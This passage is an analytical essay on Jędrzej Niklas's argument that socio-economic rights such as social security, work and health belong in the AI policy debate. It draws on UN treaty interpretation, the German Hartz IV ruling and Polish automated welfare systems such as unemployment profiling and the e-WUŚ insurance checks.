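# Jędrzej Niklas on socio-economic rights in the artificial intelligence debate

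## What are socio-economic rights, and how did Niklas come to apply them to AI?

Jędrzej Niklas is a Polish socio-legal scholar who studies how states use data and software. He argues that people who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in terms of human rights talk mostly about privacy, data protection and discrimination, and pay little attention to the rights to social security, work, health care and education. He thinks the debate misses much of what is at stake, because governments already use automated systems to help decide who receives benefits and services. He makes this claim most clearly in *What rights matter?* (Niklas and Dencik, 2021), an article on European Union policy written with the media scholar Lina Dencik.

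Socio-economic rights are human rights to material goods and conditions. Niklas's first paper on the subject uses this term for the neglected rights, and his later work calls them "social rights". United Nations texts call them "economic, social and cultural rights".

### Two groups of human rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did not separate civil and political rights from economic and social ones. That division emerged during the Cold War. Western market economies stressed civil and political rights, the Eastern bloc's planned economies stressed economic and social rights, and states ended up negotiating two treaties, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a fact sheet from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR).

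The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) mainly protects individual freedom and fair treatment by the state. It includes the rights to life, a fair trial and free expression, according to OHCHR's *Particularities of the procedures under the different treaties* (2013). The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) covers work and fair pay, trade unions, social security, food, clothing and housing, health, and education. Both treaties also protect people from discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of a trait such as sex or ethnicity.

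The UN human rights office (OHCHR) now calls the division between civil and political rights and economic, social and cultural rights "artificial and even self-defeating". Civil and political rights cost money too, since they require courts, elections and decent prisons, while part of the right to housing, the ban on forced evictions by the state, costs a government very little. Neither group of rights is obviously vaguer than the other. The right to take part in public affairs, for example, is hardly more precise than the right to take part in cultural life.

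Still, the division affected what human rights organisations did. Niklas and Dencik borrow a phrase from the human rights lawyer Philip Alston to describe social rights as the "poor stepsister" of civil rights, which came to stand for human rights as a whole. OHCHR attributes this neglect partly to Cold War tensions, a lack of academic interest and a lack of engagement by civil society. Niklas's complaint about AI is largely this older complaint about human rights practice, applied to a new field.

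The idea also has a source outside law. In a 1949 lecture, the English sociologist T. H. Marshall divided citizenship into civil, political and social elements. Civil rights depend above all on the courts, political rights on parliament and local councils, and social rights on schools and social services. In *Development of Citizenship*, Marshall defined the social element as ranging from "a modicum of economic welfare and security" to a full share in the life of a society, by that society's standards. He thought England had acquired civil rights in the eighteenth century, political rights in the nineteenth and social rights in the twentieth. Critics reply that this sequence describes only the history of white working men.

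Niklas and Dencik define socio-economic rights by the upper end of Marshall's range, and they connect them with universal public services and with redistribution through minimum incomes or progressive taxation. This goes further than the 1966 Covenant. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant has described it as neutral between capitalist, socialist and mixed economies, provided that the system is democratic and respects all human rights, so someone could accept every article and still want a separate argument for progressive taxation.

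### What a state owes

Under Article 2 of the United Nations Covenant, each state undertakes to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards the full realisation of socio-economic rights over time. Lawyers call this progressive realisation. It addresses a common doubt that these rights are only aspirations, because no government can house everyone by decree. But it also raises the worry that a government could claim to lack resources and postpone its duties indefinitely.

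The United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, answered that worry in *General comment No. 3* (1990). General comments are the Committee's authoritative interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states as the treaty does. The Committee said that some duties apply immediately, whatever a state's wealth. Each state must guarantee the rights without discrimination and, within a reasonably short time, take steps that are "deliberate, concrete and targeted". It must also secure at least the essential level of each right, which the Committee called the minimum core. If a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic schooling, the state is on the face of it in breach.

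A government may still cite a lack of resources for failing to meet these minimum needs, but it must then show that it made every effort to use what it had and gave these needs priority. Rich countries, where most of the automated systems in this debate operate, would find that hard to show.

The Committee applied all this to benefits in the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 19* (2008), which interprets the right to social security. It sorts the state's obligations under three verbs:

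- To respect the right, a state must not itself obstruct it, for example by denying some people equal access to benefits.
- To protect it, a state must stop others from obstructing it. When a private company runs a benefit scheme, the state remains responsible and needs a regulatory system with independent monitoring and penalties.
- To fulfil it, a state must set up a working scheme, tell people about it, and provide support to those who cannot secure it for themselves.

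The second duty bears directly on software, because governments often buy their welfare systems from private firms.

The Committee then gives tests for judging a social security system. Availability means that a system exists in domestic law, that public authorities take responsibility for running or supervising it, and that it covers nine risks: the need for health care, sickness, old age, unemployment, injury at work, the costs of raising children, maternity, disability and the death of a breadwinner. Adequacy means that benefits must be large enough and last long enough to provide an adequate standard of living and access to health care. The state should check regularly that recipients can afford what they need.

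To be accessible, the system should cover everyone, especially the most marginalised. The conditions for receiving a benefit must be "reasonable, proportionate and transparent", and an agency may withdraw or reduce a benefit only with due process and on reasonable grounds set out in national law. Any contributions must be affordable. Claimants should be able to get clear information, take part in administering the system, reach its offices and receive their money on time.

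If a government halves a benefit for every claimant, a lawyer who looks only for discrimination may find nothing wrong, unless the cut falls harder on a protected group. But the government must still justify the cut under the right to social security. The Committee presumes that deliberate backward steps breach the treaty, so the state must prove that it considered all the alternatives and fully used its available resources. The Committee also asks whether the people affected had a genuine say, whether there was an independent review, and whether anyone fell below the minimum.

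Much of the accessibility test consists of procedural safeguards, such as notice, explanation and appeal, which govern how an agency reaches a decision. Adequacy is a substantive standard, which governs what people end up with. Niklas's main complaint is that AI policy lacks substantive standards. But the right to social security includes both kinds of protection, so a campaigner who demands an explanation for a refused benefit is already defending part of that right.

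### The digital welfare state

An automated welfare system is software that does some of the work of a benefits office. It may check whether a person qualifies, calculate the payment, sort claimants into categories or flag suspected fraud. Some of these systems use machine learning, but many simply match two databases or add up points.

The most prominent survey of them is Alston's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019). Alston, the lawyer who used the stepsister phrase, was by then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty. He drew on visits to the United States and the United Kingdom, meetings in Berlin and Princeton, and some 60 submissions from governments, civil society groups, academics and others. He used the term "digital welfare state" for social protection that governments increasingly run through digital data and automated tools.

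Alston follows the technology through the stages of a claim, beginning with proof of identity. India's Aadhaar system holds biometric data, such as iris scans and fingerprints, on more than 1.2 billion people, and residents need it to obtain benefits and subsidies. Alston points out that people who have spent their lives in manual labour often lack readable fingerprints, which designers of such systems tend to assume everyone has.

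Governments have also automated decisions about eligibility and payment. Ontario automated its eligibility decisions in 2014 with a system built on an off-the-shelf IBM package. A year later, the province's auditor reported 1,132 cases of error in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get claimants fair treatment. In Australia, a data-matching system sent vast numbers of debt notices with very high error rates. Another Australian system can suspend a jobseeker's payments for a missed obligation without a human decision.

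Other systems score and sort people. Some governments use them to predict which children are at risk, and others to decide how much help an unemployed person should get. Alston mentions an Austrian scheme of the second kind, and a Polish one that a court found unconstitutional in 2018. Claimants often cannot find out how the software calculated a score. The last stage, communication, can also go wrong. In 2018 Sweden had to reverse a system for dealing with jobseekers after as many as 15 per cent of its decisions were probably incorrect.

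Alston's criticism goes beyond these administrative failures, which a government might say better software would fix. He writes that digitisation, which governments present as neutral modernisation, has often come with smaller budgets, fewer beneficiaries, more conditions and harsher sanctions. A right to social security makes the state accountable to citizens, but digitisation has helped to reverse this, so that people become applicants who must prove, usually online, that they deserve help. Alston wants a genuine non-digital option in every system, a role for claimants in design, and laws that compel technology companies to respect human rights. Above all, he wants governments to start by asking how technology could help welfare budgets raise the living standards of the poor.

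The report has limits as evidence. Alston collected cases, many of them from critics of the systems, so he can show that serious failures occurred in many countries, but not how common they are or whether human caseworkers make fewer mistakes. He anticipates the charge of one-sidedness and replies that the technology already has plenty of enthusiastic supporters. The link with austerity is also weaker than the rhetoric suggests, because although cuts and software arrived together in many places, governments can cut benefits without software.

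Alston agrees almost exactly with Niklas about the state of the debate. He writes that studies of AI and human rights are "overwhelmingly focused on traditional civil and political rights", but he gives no count of studies to support this. He includes privacy, fair trial, free expression and non-discrimination among these rights, although non-discrimination is an odd fit because states guarantee it in both covenants.

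Niklas had written much the same thing slightly earlier. *Conceptualizing Socio-Economic Rights in the Discussion on Artificial Intelligence* (Niklas, 2020) is a four-page paper on using these rights to assess welfare technology. Its abstract gives 26 April 2019 as the date of writing, nearly six months before the date on Alston's report, 11 October 2019. The order matters little, because Niklas posted the paper online only in May 2020 and the two men were not working in isolation. Alston cites a submission on the secrecy of scoring systems from Niklas and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE). The agreement between Niklas and Alston is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

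### Niklas's route to the argument

Niklas trained as a lawyer and spent six years as a legal and policy specialist at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish organisation that campaigns on surveillance. His work there covered data protection, automated decisions and the surveillance of vulnerable groups, according to LSE. His doctorate in public international law from the University of Warsaw, however, was on the human right to health, according to a GISWatch author profile from his Panoptykon years.

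This combination probably explains much of how Niklas came to apply socio-economic rights to AI. A privacy specialist will ask what data a system for sorting the unemployed holds and who can see them, while someone who specialises in the right to health is used to asking whether people actually get treatment and can ask the same sort of question about a job centre.

At LSE, Niklas joined a project called Justice, Equity and Technology and studied how European civil society groups understood "hi-tech" discrimination. He also worked on a 2019 University of Leeds project on diversity data in the games industry, which has little to do with his argument about AI. His work at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, which studies data technologies as a matter of social justice, is much more relevant, because there he and his colleague Dencik turned from individual welfare systems to European AI policy.

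Niklas's research then moved away from welfare. At the Polish Academy of Sciences, he studied how data technologies change the governance of public forests, a project described in the Academy's *DATAFORESTS*. He now teaches AI governance and technology policy at the University of Cambridge, where an undated staff page, *Mr Jedrzej Niklas*, lists him as Senior Teaching Associate in AI Ethics and Society.

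The texts that matter for the argument are these:

- 2015: *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a Panoptykon report with Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz.
- 2019: *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, a journal article with Gangadharan.
- 2019, online from 2020: *Conceptualizing Socio-Economic Rights in the Discussion on Artificial Intelligence*, the four-page paper.
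- 2020: *Human Rights-Based Approach to AI and Algorithms*, a handbook chapter on welfare technologies.
- 2021: *What rights matter?*, the article with Dencik, based on responses to a European Commission consultation on AI.

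## What does Niklas say socio-economic rights would add?

Niklas wrote his four-page 2019 paper in response to reports that automated systems were keeping people from public services and harming those who were already vulnerable. In the paper's abstract, he argues that socio-economic rights already offer much of the remedy. He thinks their established principles, concepts and methods can guide developers and officials, strengthen the civil society groups and communities that welfare systems affect, and help people assess those systems.

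These uses have different requirements. Someone who assesses a system needs a test that the system could fail, and the UN Committee's tests of availability, adequacy and accessibility come fairly close. A developer needs something more like a specification, and "benefits must be adequate" is little help in writing an eligibility check. Campaigners mainly need a claim that politicians and the public will recognise.

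Niklas compared socio-economic rights with privacy and non-discrimination later in 2019, in GISWatch's chapter on Poland, *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights*; the abstract does not make this comparison. He writes that privacy and data protection remain "central frames", but he thinks they deal with narrow informational harms and often miss injustices that fall on whole groups. He also divides socio-economic rights into procedural elements, such as a say in policy and transparency in individual decisions, and substantive ones, such as access to particular services.

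### From fair decisions to adequate benefits

The contrast is sharpest in the Digital Freedom Fund's *The right to social security* (2020), a short post that Niklas wrote for Human Rights Day. Together with his other texts, it yields this argument:

1. Welfare software affects what people receive.
2. Data protection and due process mostly govern how an agency uses data and reaches decisions.
3. An agency can follow those rules and still leave someone without enough to live on.
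4. People therefore also need a standard for what they end up with.

In his handbook chapter, *Human Rights-Based Approach to AI and Algorithms* (2020), Niklas gives some background to the claim about software. Welfare agencies adopted automated systems early, hoping to make their work more efficient and standardised. But political and economic factors shape the decision to process data and to use a particular algorithm, so Niklas agrees with the political theorist Langdon Winner that technology is not neutral. On this view, a minister who buys a system to save money may be deciding who gets which benefits, even if the ministry calls the purchase an IT upgrade.

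His account of data protection and due process is more debatable. In the 2020 post, he writes that they often focus on consent, control over information and the chance to appeal, whereas the right to social security draws attention to actual losses, such as a smaller benefit or no help during illness. He calls this the "material end" of digital rights.

Yet a civil right such as privacy can defeat an entire scheme, not just correct its procedures. In 2020 a Dutch court found that SyRI, a fraud-scoring system that combined up to 17 government databases, violated the right to private life. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026), a post by a specialist at the International Labour Office, attributes the ruling to the system's opacity and its focus on poor areas. The ruling did not, however, entitle anyone to a larger benefit.

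European case law supports Niklas on that narrower point. In a chapter of Jongste, Klosse and colleagues' *The Right to Social Security* (2025), the social security lawyer Gijsbert Vonk notes that the European Court of Human Rights now reviews benefit recoveries, sanctions and medical assessments. But the Court has held that the European Convention gives nobody a right to money from the state to maintain a certain standard of living. In theory the Court can require help in cases of extreme destitution, but that is much less than guaranteeing a decent minimum income.

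Non-discrimination concerns results as well as procedures, but only by comparing people with one another, so it does not fit neatly on either side of Niklas's contrast. In a post for the London School of Economics (LSE), Niklas complains that the AI debate often reduces discrimination to biased models or a lack of diversity among designers. He wants researchers to consider people's needs, material equality and how the state distributes resources.

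Niklas describes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar laws as possible "subsidiary legislation", which can protect the procedural fairness, transparency and equal treatment that socio-economic rights also require. He would like a more egalitarian reading of these laws, and he thinks data protection authorities would have to actively help develop it.

In the LSE post, Niklas no longer relies only on existing theory. He writes that socio-economic rights need "some reinterpretation" as well as new laws and safeguards to maintain fair working conditions and adequate social protection. He also calls for new social policies to address changes such as those in the labour market, or to reduce the harm that technology helps to cause. He offers these as directions for reform, without proposing a formula for adequacy or saying which authority should enforce it.

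### Social security, work, health and housing

Niklas has most to say about social security. His 2020 post gives examples of automated welfare systems from India, the Netherlands, Kenya and Poland. He objects that such systems often produce flawed results and make decisions harder to challenge, and that online-only services exclude people who lack an internet connection or digital skills. He also connects the technology with budget cuts, punitive welfare policies and the growing power of technology companies over public decisions.

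The LSE post discusses effects of AI on work beyond the familiar worry about job losses. Niklas cites the British retailer Tesco, which made workers wear electronic armbands that tracked their movements, productivity and breaks. Employers also use AI in decisions about hiring, pay, hours and performance, and workers may not know enough about how these decisions are made. Niklas links these practices to rights to fair wages, paid holidays, trade unions and strikes.

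The legal reform he singles out is nevertheless largely procedural. The draft EU directive on platform work, which covers people who find jobs through apps, would make the algorithms more transparent, ensure human monitoring of working conditions and let workers contest automated decisions. Those protections could help a courier discover why an app cut her pay, but they would not settle what a fair wage is. Niklas might reply that workers need this information before they can bargain over pay. That is plausible, but it would mean that procedural safeguards matter more than his contrast suggests.

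His main health example is a Polish database that checks whether patients have insurance. An error in it can keep a patient from seeing a doctor. He is interested in who gets treatment rather than in the accuracy of medical AI. Niklas and Dencik also quote a Dutch legal organisation's warning that automatic "optimisation" of medical resources and waiting times could threaten the rights to health and life. They do not turn the warning into a test for hospital software.

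Niklas writes almost nothing about housing. The Polish chapter mentions homeless people, but as patients who lack the address or documents needed to prove their insurance. One could make a similar argument about software that ranks applicants for social housing, since a fair ranking does not create more homes. Niklas does not make this argument, so his general claim about socio-economic rights rests mainly on welfare benefits and employment.

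### An accurate system that pays too little

An invented example, not Niklas's, illustrates the proposed addition. Suppose a country's law sets a basic benefit at 600 a month, but food, rent, heating and other basic needs cost 800, and claimants have no other income. The agency's software makes no errors, treats everyone alike and explains each decision in plain language, and officials hear appeals promptly.

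| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Data protection | Satisfied: the data are accurate and secure, and the agency uses them lawfully |
| Non-discrimination | Satisfied, unless a protected group has higher needs that the flat payment ignores |
| Due process | Satisfied: claimants receive notice, reasons and a hearing |
| Right to social security: accessibility | Satisfied: everyone who qualifies can claim and receives the money |
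| Right to social security: adequacy | Not satisfied: the benefit covers only three quarters of basic needs |

A claimant can appeal, but the appeal will only confirm that 600 is the correct amount. The fault is in the benefit law, because an official with a calculator would have to pay the same sum.

Now suppose that the law grants 800, but the software wrongly counts an old job as current income and deducts 200. The claimant is just as poor as before, but this time the error is in the software. Rules on accurate data and a working appeal should be enough to correct it. Socio-economic rights therefore add most when the software works as intended, which is a slight difficulty for an argument about AI.

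### Can courts enforce these rights?

Niklas and Dencik acknowledge that socio-economic rights often require public spending and that lawyers have regarded them as hard for courts to assess, but they discuss the problem only briefly. Judges are used to deciding whether an agency gave someone a fair hearing, but it is less obvious that they should decide whether a given sum is enough to live on.

Max Gelissen, another contributor to Jongste and colleagues, gives a better answer. Gelissen considers two criticisms of the minimum core. One is that poor states may be unable to pay for it. The other is that there may be no objective way to define it, in which case elected legislators have a better claim than judges to set its level. His main evidence that a court can handle these problems is the German Federal Constitutional Court's 2010 judgment on Hartz IV, a basic benefit for people in need.

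The German constitution has no list of socio-economic rights, but the Court derived a right to a minimum income from human dignity and the principle of the social state. This minimum covers food, clothing, housing, heating and health, and the means to maintain relationships and take a basic part in social, cultural and political life. The legislature decides how much money that requires.

The Court did not find that the benefit, 345 euros a month for a single adult, was evidently insufficient. But it found serious faults in how the legislature had reached the figure. Officials had deducted some types of spending on the basis of guesses. The annual adjustment followed pensions rather than living costs. Younger children received 60 per cent of the adult rate, although nobody had investigated what children need. The scheme also made no provision for people with unusual recurring costs.

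The judges declared the rules unconstitutional but left them in force so that claimants would not lose their income. They gave the legislature until the end of 2010 to correct them and created an immediate entitlement for people with special recurring needs. So the Court enforced a substantive right largely by checking how the legislature had calculated the benefit, without setting the amount itself. In the invented example, a court reluctant to order 800 could still ask how the government arrived at 600.

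Gelissen's other case is closer to the problems of automated administration, although it concerned a legal rule rather than software. Marcia Trujillo Calero, an unpaid domestic worker in Ecuador, missed eight months of pension contributions and later paid the arrears. Under the rules, her membership had ended automatically after six missed months in a row. The social security institute did not tell her, and kept accepting her payments for more than five years before refusing her a pension.

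In 2018 the UN Committee found that Ecuador had violated her right to social security. It criticised the lack of notice, which is all a purely procedural ruling could have covered, as well as the harshness of the rule for unpaid domestic workers and discrimination against women. It also found that Ecuador had failed to provide any alternative support for older people without a contributory pension.

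These cases show that judges and expert bodies can apply socio-economic rights without running the welfare budget, but not that claimants can rely on this everywhere. The Committee's findings do not bind states as a court judgment would. Mark Steijns writes in the same collection that Dutch law does not treat the constitutional provision on social security as a right that individuals can enforce. Danny Pieters, also writing there, thinks these rights should be defined mainly through democratic processes. I think the objection that these rights are vague is manageable in countries with courts like Germany's and more serious elsewhere.

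### A minimum is not equality

The historian Samuel Moyn raises a different difficulty in *Not Enough* (2018), which is that human rights may secure a minimum for the poor without narrowing the gap between rich and poor. In the invented example, a government could satisfy the adequacy test by raising the benefit from 600 to 800, even if the incomes of the richest doubled.

*Recovering Social Rights* (Bhuta, 2023) makes the wider version of this criticism. Since 1990, more countries have written socio-economic rights into their constitutions and laws, yet inequality within states has grown. Bhuta cites a calculation that the top 1 per cent's share of American national income, before taxes and benefits, rose by 88.8 per cent between 1977 and 2014. But the United States has never ratified the Covenant on socio-economic rights, so this figure is weak evidence about what the treaty can achieve.

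Niklas and Dencik partly accept Moyn's point. They agree that people who care about inequality must also deal with taxation, redistribution, public money and control over infrastructure, and that arguments about rights may not easily capture these matters. But they cite two legal scholars against dismissing socio-economic rights completely. Amy Kapczynski thinks these rights can support claims to public infrastructure and help to reshape markets. Alicia Yamin thinks they can change arguments about budgets and institutions, and alter the position of people who rely on public services.

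Bhuta accepts much of the criticism of socio-economic rights as they exist today, but responds by pointing to an older and more ambitious tradition in English radicalism, French economic thought and the Jacobins. In the nineteenth century, people used the idea of social rights to demand equal citizenship and a state that would organise the economy to achieve it. On this account, the idea helped to create the social state.

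This history shows that people can use the language of rights to demand equality, but the 1966 Covenant still sets no limit on inequality. Moyn's objection therefore somewhat weakens the case for Niklas and Dencik's broad definition, which includes redistribution, but it does little to weaken the simpler claim that a benefit should be large enough to live on.

### Is the real problem welfare policy?

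A critic could also use the invented example to argue that Niklas is wrong to focus on the software, because if the law sets the benefit too low, campaigners should change the law rather than the software. Frota comes close to this view when he writes that the "determining factor is not the technology but the policy logic it operationalizes".

In *The Automated Welfare State*, Carney (2023) makes a similar point about Australia: "Automation as such has not been the issue". Early computer systems saved time and protected the quality of decisions as the benefits agency lost experienced staff. Carney blames the later debt scandal on a rush to go digital and on failures of governance, design, ethics and law.

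But software can also change what a policy delivers. In 2021 Australia's disability insurance agency proposed to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores that would assign each person one of 400 standard support budgets. The agency wanted more consistent decisions, and people with good recent medical reports did have an advantage. Critics feared that people whose needs did not fit the standard budgets would get smaller and less suitable packages. The government shelved the plan that July.

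Carney also describes an app that Arkansas used to meet a federal requirement to verify carers' work. Carers triggered a breach if they ran an errand or accompanied a disabled person off the property. Virginia had to meet the same requirement but used the exemption available for people who directed their own care. Clients in the two states had different experiences partly because officials made different choices about the app.

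The losses were larger in Serbia. Frota, citing Amnesty International, reports that the country's Social Card registry excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people from support. Some records listed cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap, and one counted a donation for a funeral as income. The system also gave social workers less discretion to check people's circumstances in person, which removed a likely way of correcting its mistakes.

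A useful test is whether the claimant would still lose out if a competent official applied the same law by hand. In the 600 example the claimant would, so the campaign should target the benefit law. In Serbia, many people probably would not have lost out. Niklas can accept this distinction, since the LSE post calls for changes to social policy as well as technology policy. But it limits what one can reasonably expect from AI regulation, which is poorly suited to setting benefit levels.

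### Recent work on automated benefits

Later writers have applied the right to social security to automated decisions in more detail. Frota distinguishes between systems that apply a fixed legal formula, systems that predict need with a readable statistical formula, and machine-learning systems, whose rules people may be unable to inspect. Portugal's online calculators belong to the first group and let people work out their entitlement with the same formula the administration uses. Frota would let agencies use predictions to inform decisions about entitlement, but not to make them. He also wants governments to assess a system's effects on adequacy, equality and dignity before introducing it.

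That last proposal is a practical version of the kind of assessment Niklas had in mind in 2019. An agency could test a new system on past claims and count both the system's errors and the people who would fall below a minimum income, though somebody would still have to define that minimum.

Vonk's proposals are less comfortable for Niklas. He agrees that privacy and other civil rights cannot carry the whole burden, but he thinks the usual tests of availability, accessibility and adequacy are insufficient too. Lawyers developed them to make states build welfare systems, and now some of those systems mistreat the people they were supposed to help. Vonk therefore wants the right to social security to include stronger standards for the treatment of individuals:

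- Compensation: agencies should give extra support to disadvantaged people and take account of their actual capacities.
- Elevation: conditions attached to a benefit should improve the recipient's position, rather than merely discipline them.
- Participation: recipients should have a say in policy and administration, directly or through representatives.

A change in Dutch case law illustrates the idea of compensation. For years, the highest administrative court held that the authorities had to recover the full amount of any wrongly paid childcare benefit. In 2019 it began letting them consider proportionality, partly because research had shown how debt and stress limit people's ability to manage their affairs. The court did not base this change on the right to social security, though Vonk thinks it should follow from that right. Niklas wants to add material outcomes to a debate about procedure,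 whereas Vonk finds that social security law has paid too little attention to how officials treat people.

Anne Spijkstra's chapter in the same book shows how much procedural rights are still needed. Spijkstra examines welfare sanctions under the principle of equality of arms, which requires each side in a legal dispute to have a fair chance to present its case. Claimants who cannot find out how an algorithm selected them for investigation struggle to identify bias or challenge the sanction, and a higher benefit rate would not solve that problem.

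The UN Committee has so far done little on AI specifically. In 2025, it asked the United Kingdom for an independent review of benefit rules, including the use of a digital-only automated application system (Human Rights Tracker, 2025). The Committee closed its seventy-ninth session on 25 February 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). In the UN's *Closing of session* transcript, the chair lists "an initial reflection" on AI and economic, social and cultural rights among the matters discussed.

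## What do Poland's automated welfare systems show?

Niklas's argument grew out of Polish welfare administration, and in the 2019 GISWatch chapter he describes four cases from it. Three are fairly simple computer systems, and the fourth is a mathematical formula that involves no automation. Niklas admits that the systems are not very sophisticated and offers them as early lessons for governments considering AI.

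He and others have studied the scoring of unemployed people far more closely than the other three systems. Job centres used this scoring from 2014 to 2019.

### How job centres scored the unemployed

The labour ministry began work on the scheme in 2012, when more than two million Poles were registered as unemployed. Job centres had little to offer them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that fewer than 13 per cent took part in an employment programme, such as training or a subsidised job, in 2011. About 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so in practice caseworkers chose whom to help. The ministry could not give orders to job centres, which belong to local government, but it could propose new laws and supply the software.

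The scoring worked like this:

1. The software took eight facts from the person's registration, such as age, sex and education.
2. A caseworker asked 16 more questions in an interview and picked from fixed answers on a screen. A question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers.
3. The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points. More points meant that the person was supposedly harder to employ.
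4. It added up the points under two headings, one for how far the person was from getting a job and one for how willing the person seemed to take one, and weighted them.
5. It compared the result with fixed cut-off points and recommended one of three profiles.
6. The caseworker accepted the profile or changed it, and had to give reasons only for a change.

The profile determined what help the person could apply for. The shares below come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), in which Niklas draws on the 2015 Panoptykon report.

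| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and other services only in justified cases |
| II | 65% | The full range if funds allowed, with penalties for not cooperating |
| III | 33% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that hardly existed |

Kuba and Staszewska (2022) explain in *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* that a person who refused profiling lost the official status of unemployed for a time. Since that status came with free public health insurance, refusing could also put the person's access to a doctor at risk.

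The ministry kept the scoring secret because it thought people would manipulate their answers. The questions became public only after Panoptykon intervened, and the points only after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that the formula was public information. Until then, unemployed people did not know which facts counted, which answers the caseworker had selected or how the software calculated the result.

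The two main complaints in the 2015 report were secrecy and discrimination. According to a summary by the Panoptykon Foundation (2016), the report objected to criteria such as disability and place of residence, and its first recommendation was more transparency. Niklas later mentions accusations that the system treated single mothers, disabled people and rural residents unfairly. These accusations are plausible because the ministry's regulation listed sex, degree of disability and distance from potential workplaces as factors. A disability could therefore add points, and enough points put a person in the profile with the least help. But Niklas gives no figures comparing how these groups fared.

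In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job-centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. Many nevertheless treated its result as final. Others made it one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Staff formally corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles, but this understates their influence, because they could also change the result by entering different answers. Niklas concludes that how automated a system is depends mainly on the people who use it, whatever its designers intended.

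### A quota inside the formula

Some of the most damaging evidence appeared after Niklas wrote his chapter. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal ministry documents and interviewed 12 people involved in making the algorithm or the law. They found that officials had adjusted the formula to put 60 per cent of unemployed people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the other two. Officials later raised the target for profile II to 70 per cent and lowered the others to 15 per cent each, without telling parliament or the public. The ministry expected this change to affect hundreds of thousands of people. The ministry had never estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The shares Niklas reports match neither target, so the formula apparently did not ration help as the ministry intended either.

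This study is not fully independent of Niklas, who was Sztandar-Sztanderska's co-author in 2015, belonged to the wider research project and commented on a draft. But the key evidence comes from the ministry's files.

The questionnaire also put people who relied on their rights at a disadvantage. Its designers treated an interest in health insurance or benefits as a sign of low employability, although the law tied health insurance to registration. Another question was what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included working without a contract and commuting for longer than the law could require. The ministry's handbook classed every answer as a sign of a good attitude except "I'm not prepared to do anything".

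The main socio-economic right involved is the right to work. Kuba and Staszewska argue that it includes help with finding a job, citing the 1966 Covenant, the European Social Charter and the Polish constitution's commitment to full employment. The law allows extra help for disadvantaged groups, but in their view this cannot justify excluding other people from most services. They warn that the exclusion could entrench unemployment.

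A privacy review would check whether the ministry had a legal basis for collecting the 24 answers and whether people could see their data. A bias review would compare the profiles of groups such as women and men. A system could pass both reviews and still put a third of all unemployed people, accurately and evenly, into a group that got almost nothing. It could also pass while rewarding people for being willing to work without a contract.

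The software was part of the problem here. The statute required job centres to choose help appropriate to a person's needs, and a competent official applying it by hand would have had no quota to meet. But the programmes had room for only 13 people in 100, so even the fairest assessment would have left most people without a place.

### Health insurance, fraud checks and disability funds

The other three cases are less well documented. One is e-WUŚ, a system introduced in 2013 that checks a patient's insurance before each visit to a doctor or hospital. It relies on data from the National Health Fund and the social insurance agency, and wrong or outdated records have caused thousands of mistakes. The government responded by allowing patients shown as uninsured to sign a statement disagreeing with the result, see the doctor anyway and provide proof, usually payslips, within two weeks.

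Niklas thinks this works well in most cases, but it works less well for people without the right papers, because e-WUŚ identifies patients by their national ID number, which some migrants do not have even when they live in Poland legally. In 2018 the Polish press reported that a doctor's surgery had turned away a Romani migrant and her ill daughter. The immediate reason was an error in e-WUŚ, but Niklas attributes the incident to the staff's prejudice.

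The right to health is at stake. Data protection law already requires accurate records, and a bias review should reveal that e-WUŚ fails migrants. Neither would address the situation of the around two million people whom the system correctly identifies as uninsured, including undeclared workers, freelancers and homeless people. A more accurate database would not help them. Niklas mentions an argument that the system costs more to develop and maintain than insuring everyone would, but he gives no figures.

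The Central Base of Beneficiaries holds millions of records on welfare recipients. Officials can use it to check whether an applicant already gets a similar benefit in another commune, and can search other databases for the applicant's work and tax history. A match may mean that the applicant does not qualify, or may suggest fraud, so these checks affect the right to social security. Niklas accepts that large social programmes need automation, but he objects that officials expanded the fraud checks without public discussion and sometimes without a clear legal basis. They treated data-sharing agreements as technical matters, although these could determine who received support.

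A privacy review would identify the missing legal basis, but it would probably not cover how an applicant pays for food while an official investigates a false match, or whether the database leaves social workers less time to help people. Of the four cases, this one supports Niklas's argument the least. He found no information about errors or harm to claimants, and his evidence that the system frustrates social workers comes from a web forum where they discuss it.

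The non-automated formula divides money from the State Fund for Rehabilitation of Disabled People among local governments. It uses unemployment statistics and the numbers of disabled adults and children, taken partly from the 2011 census. Disability organisations and local governments say the census misrepresented the disabled population. As a result, some areas received too little money and many disabled people went without the help they needed. Education and support for disabled children suffered most, so the right to education is at stake, along with the rights to health care and an adequate standard of living.

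A privacy review would find almost nothing wrong here, because the formula uses totals for whole areas and anyone can read it in the law. A bias review looking for unequal treatment of individuals might also miss the problem, since the formula makes no decisions about individuals. This case therefore best supports Niklas's view that privacy law is not enough, although it has the least to do with AI. The remedy was also political. In 2018 civil society groups won changes that directed more money to certain kinds of support, but they had to propose amendments in the language of the formula, and they did not get the census method corrected.

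### The courts ruled on privacy and data

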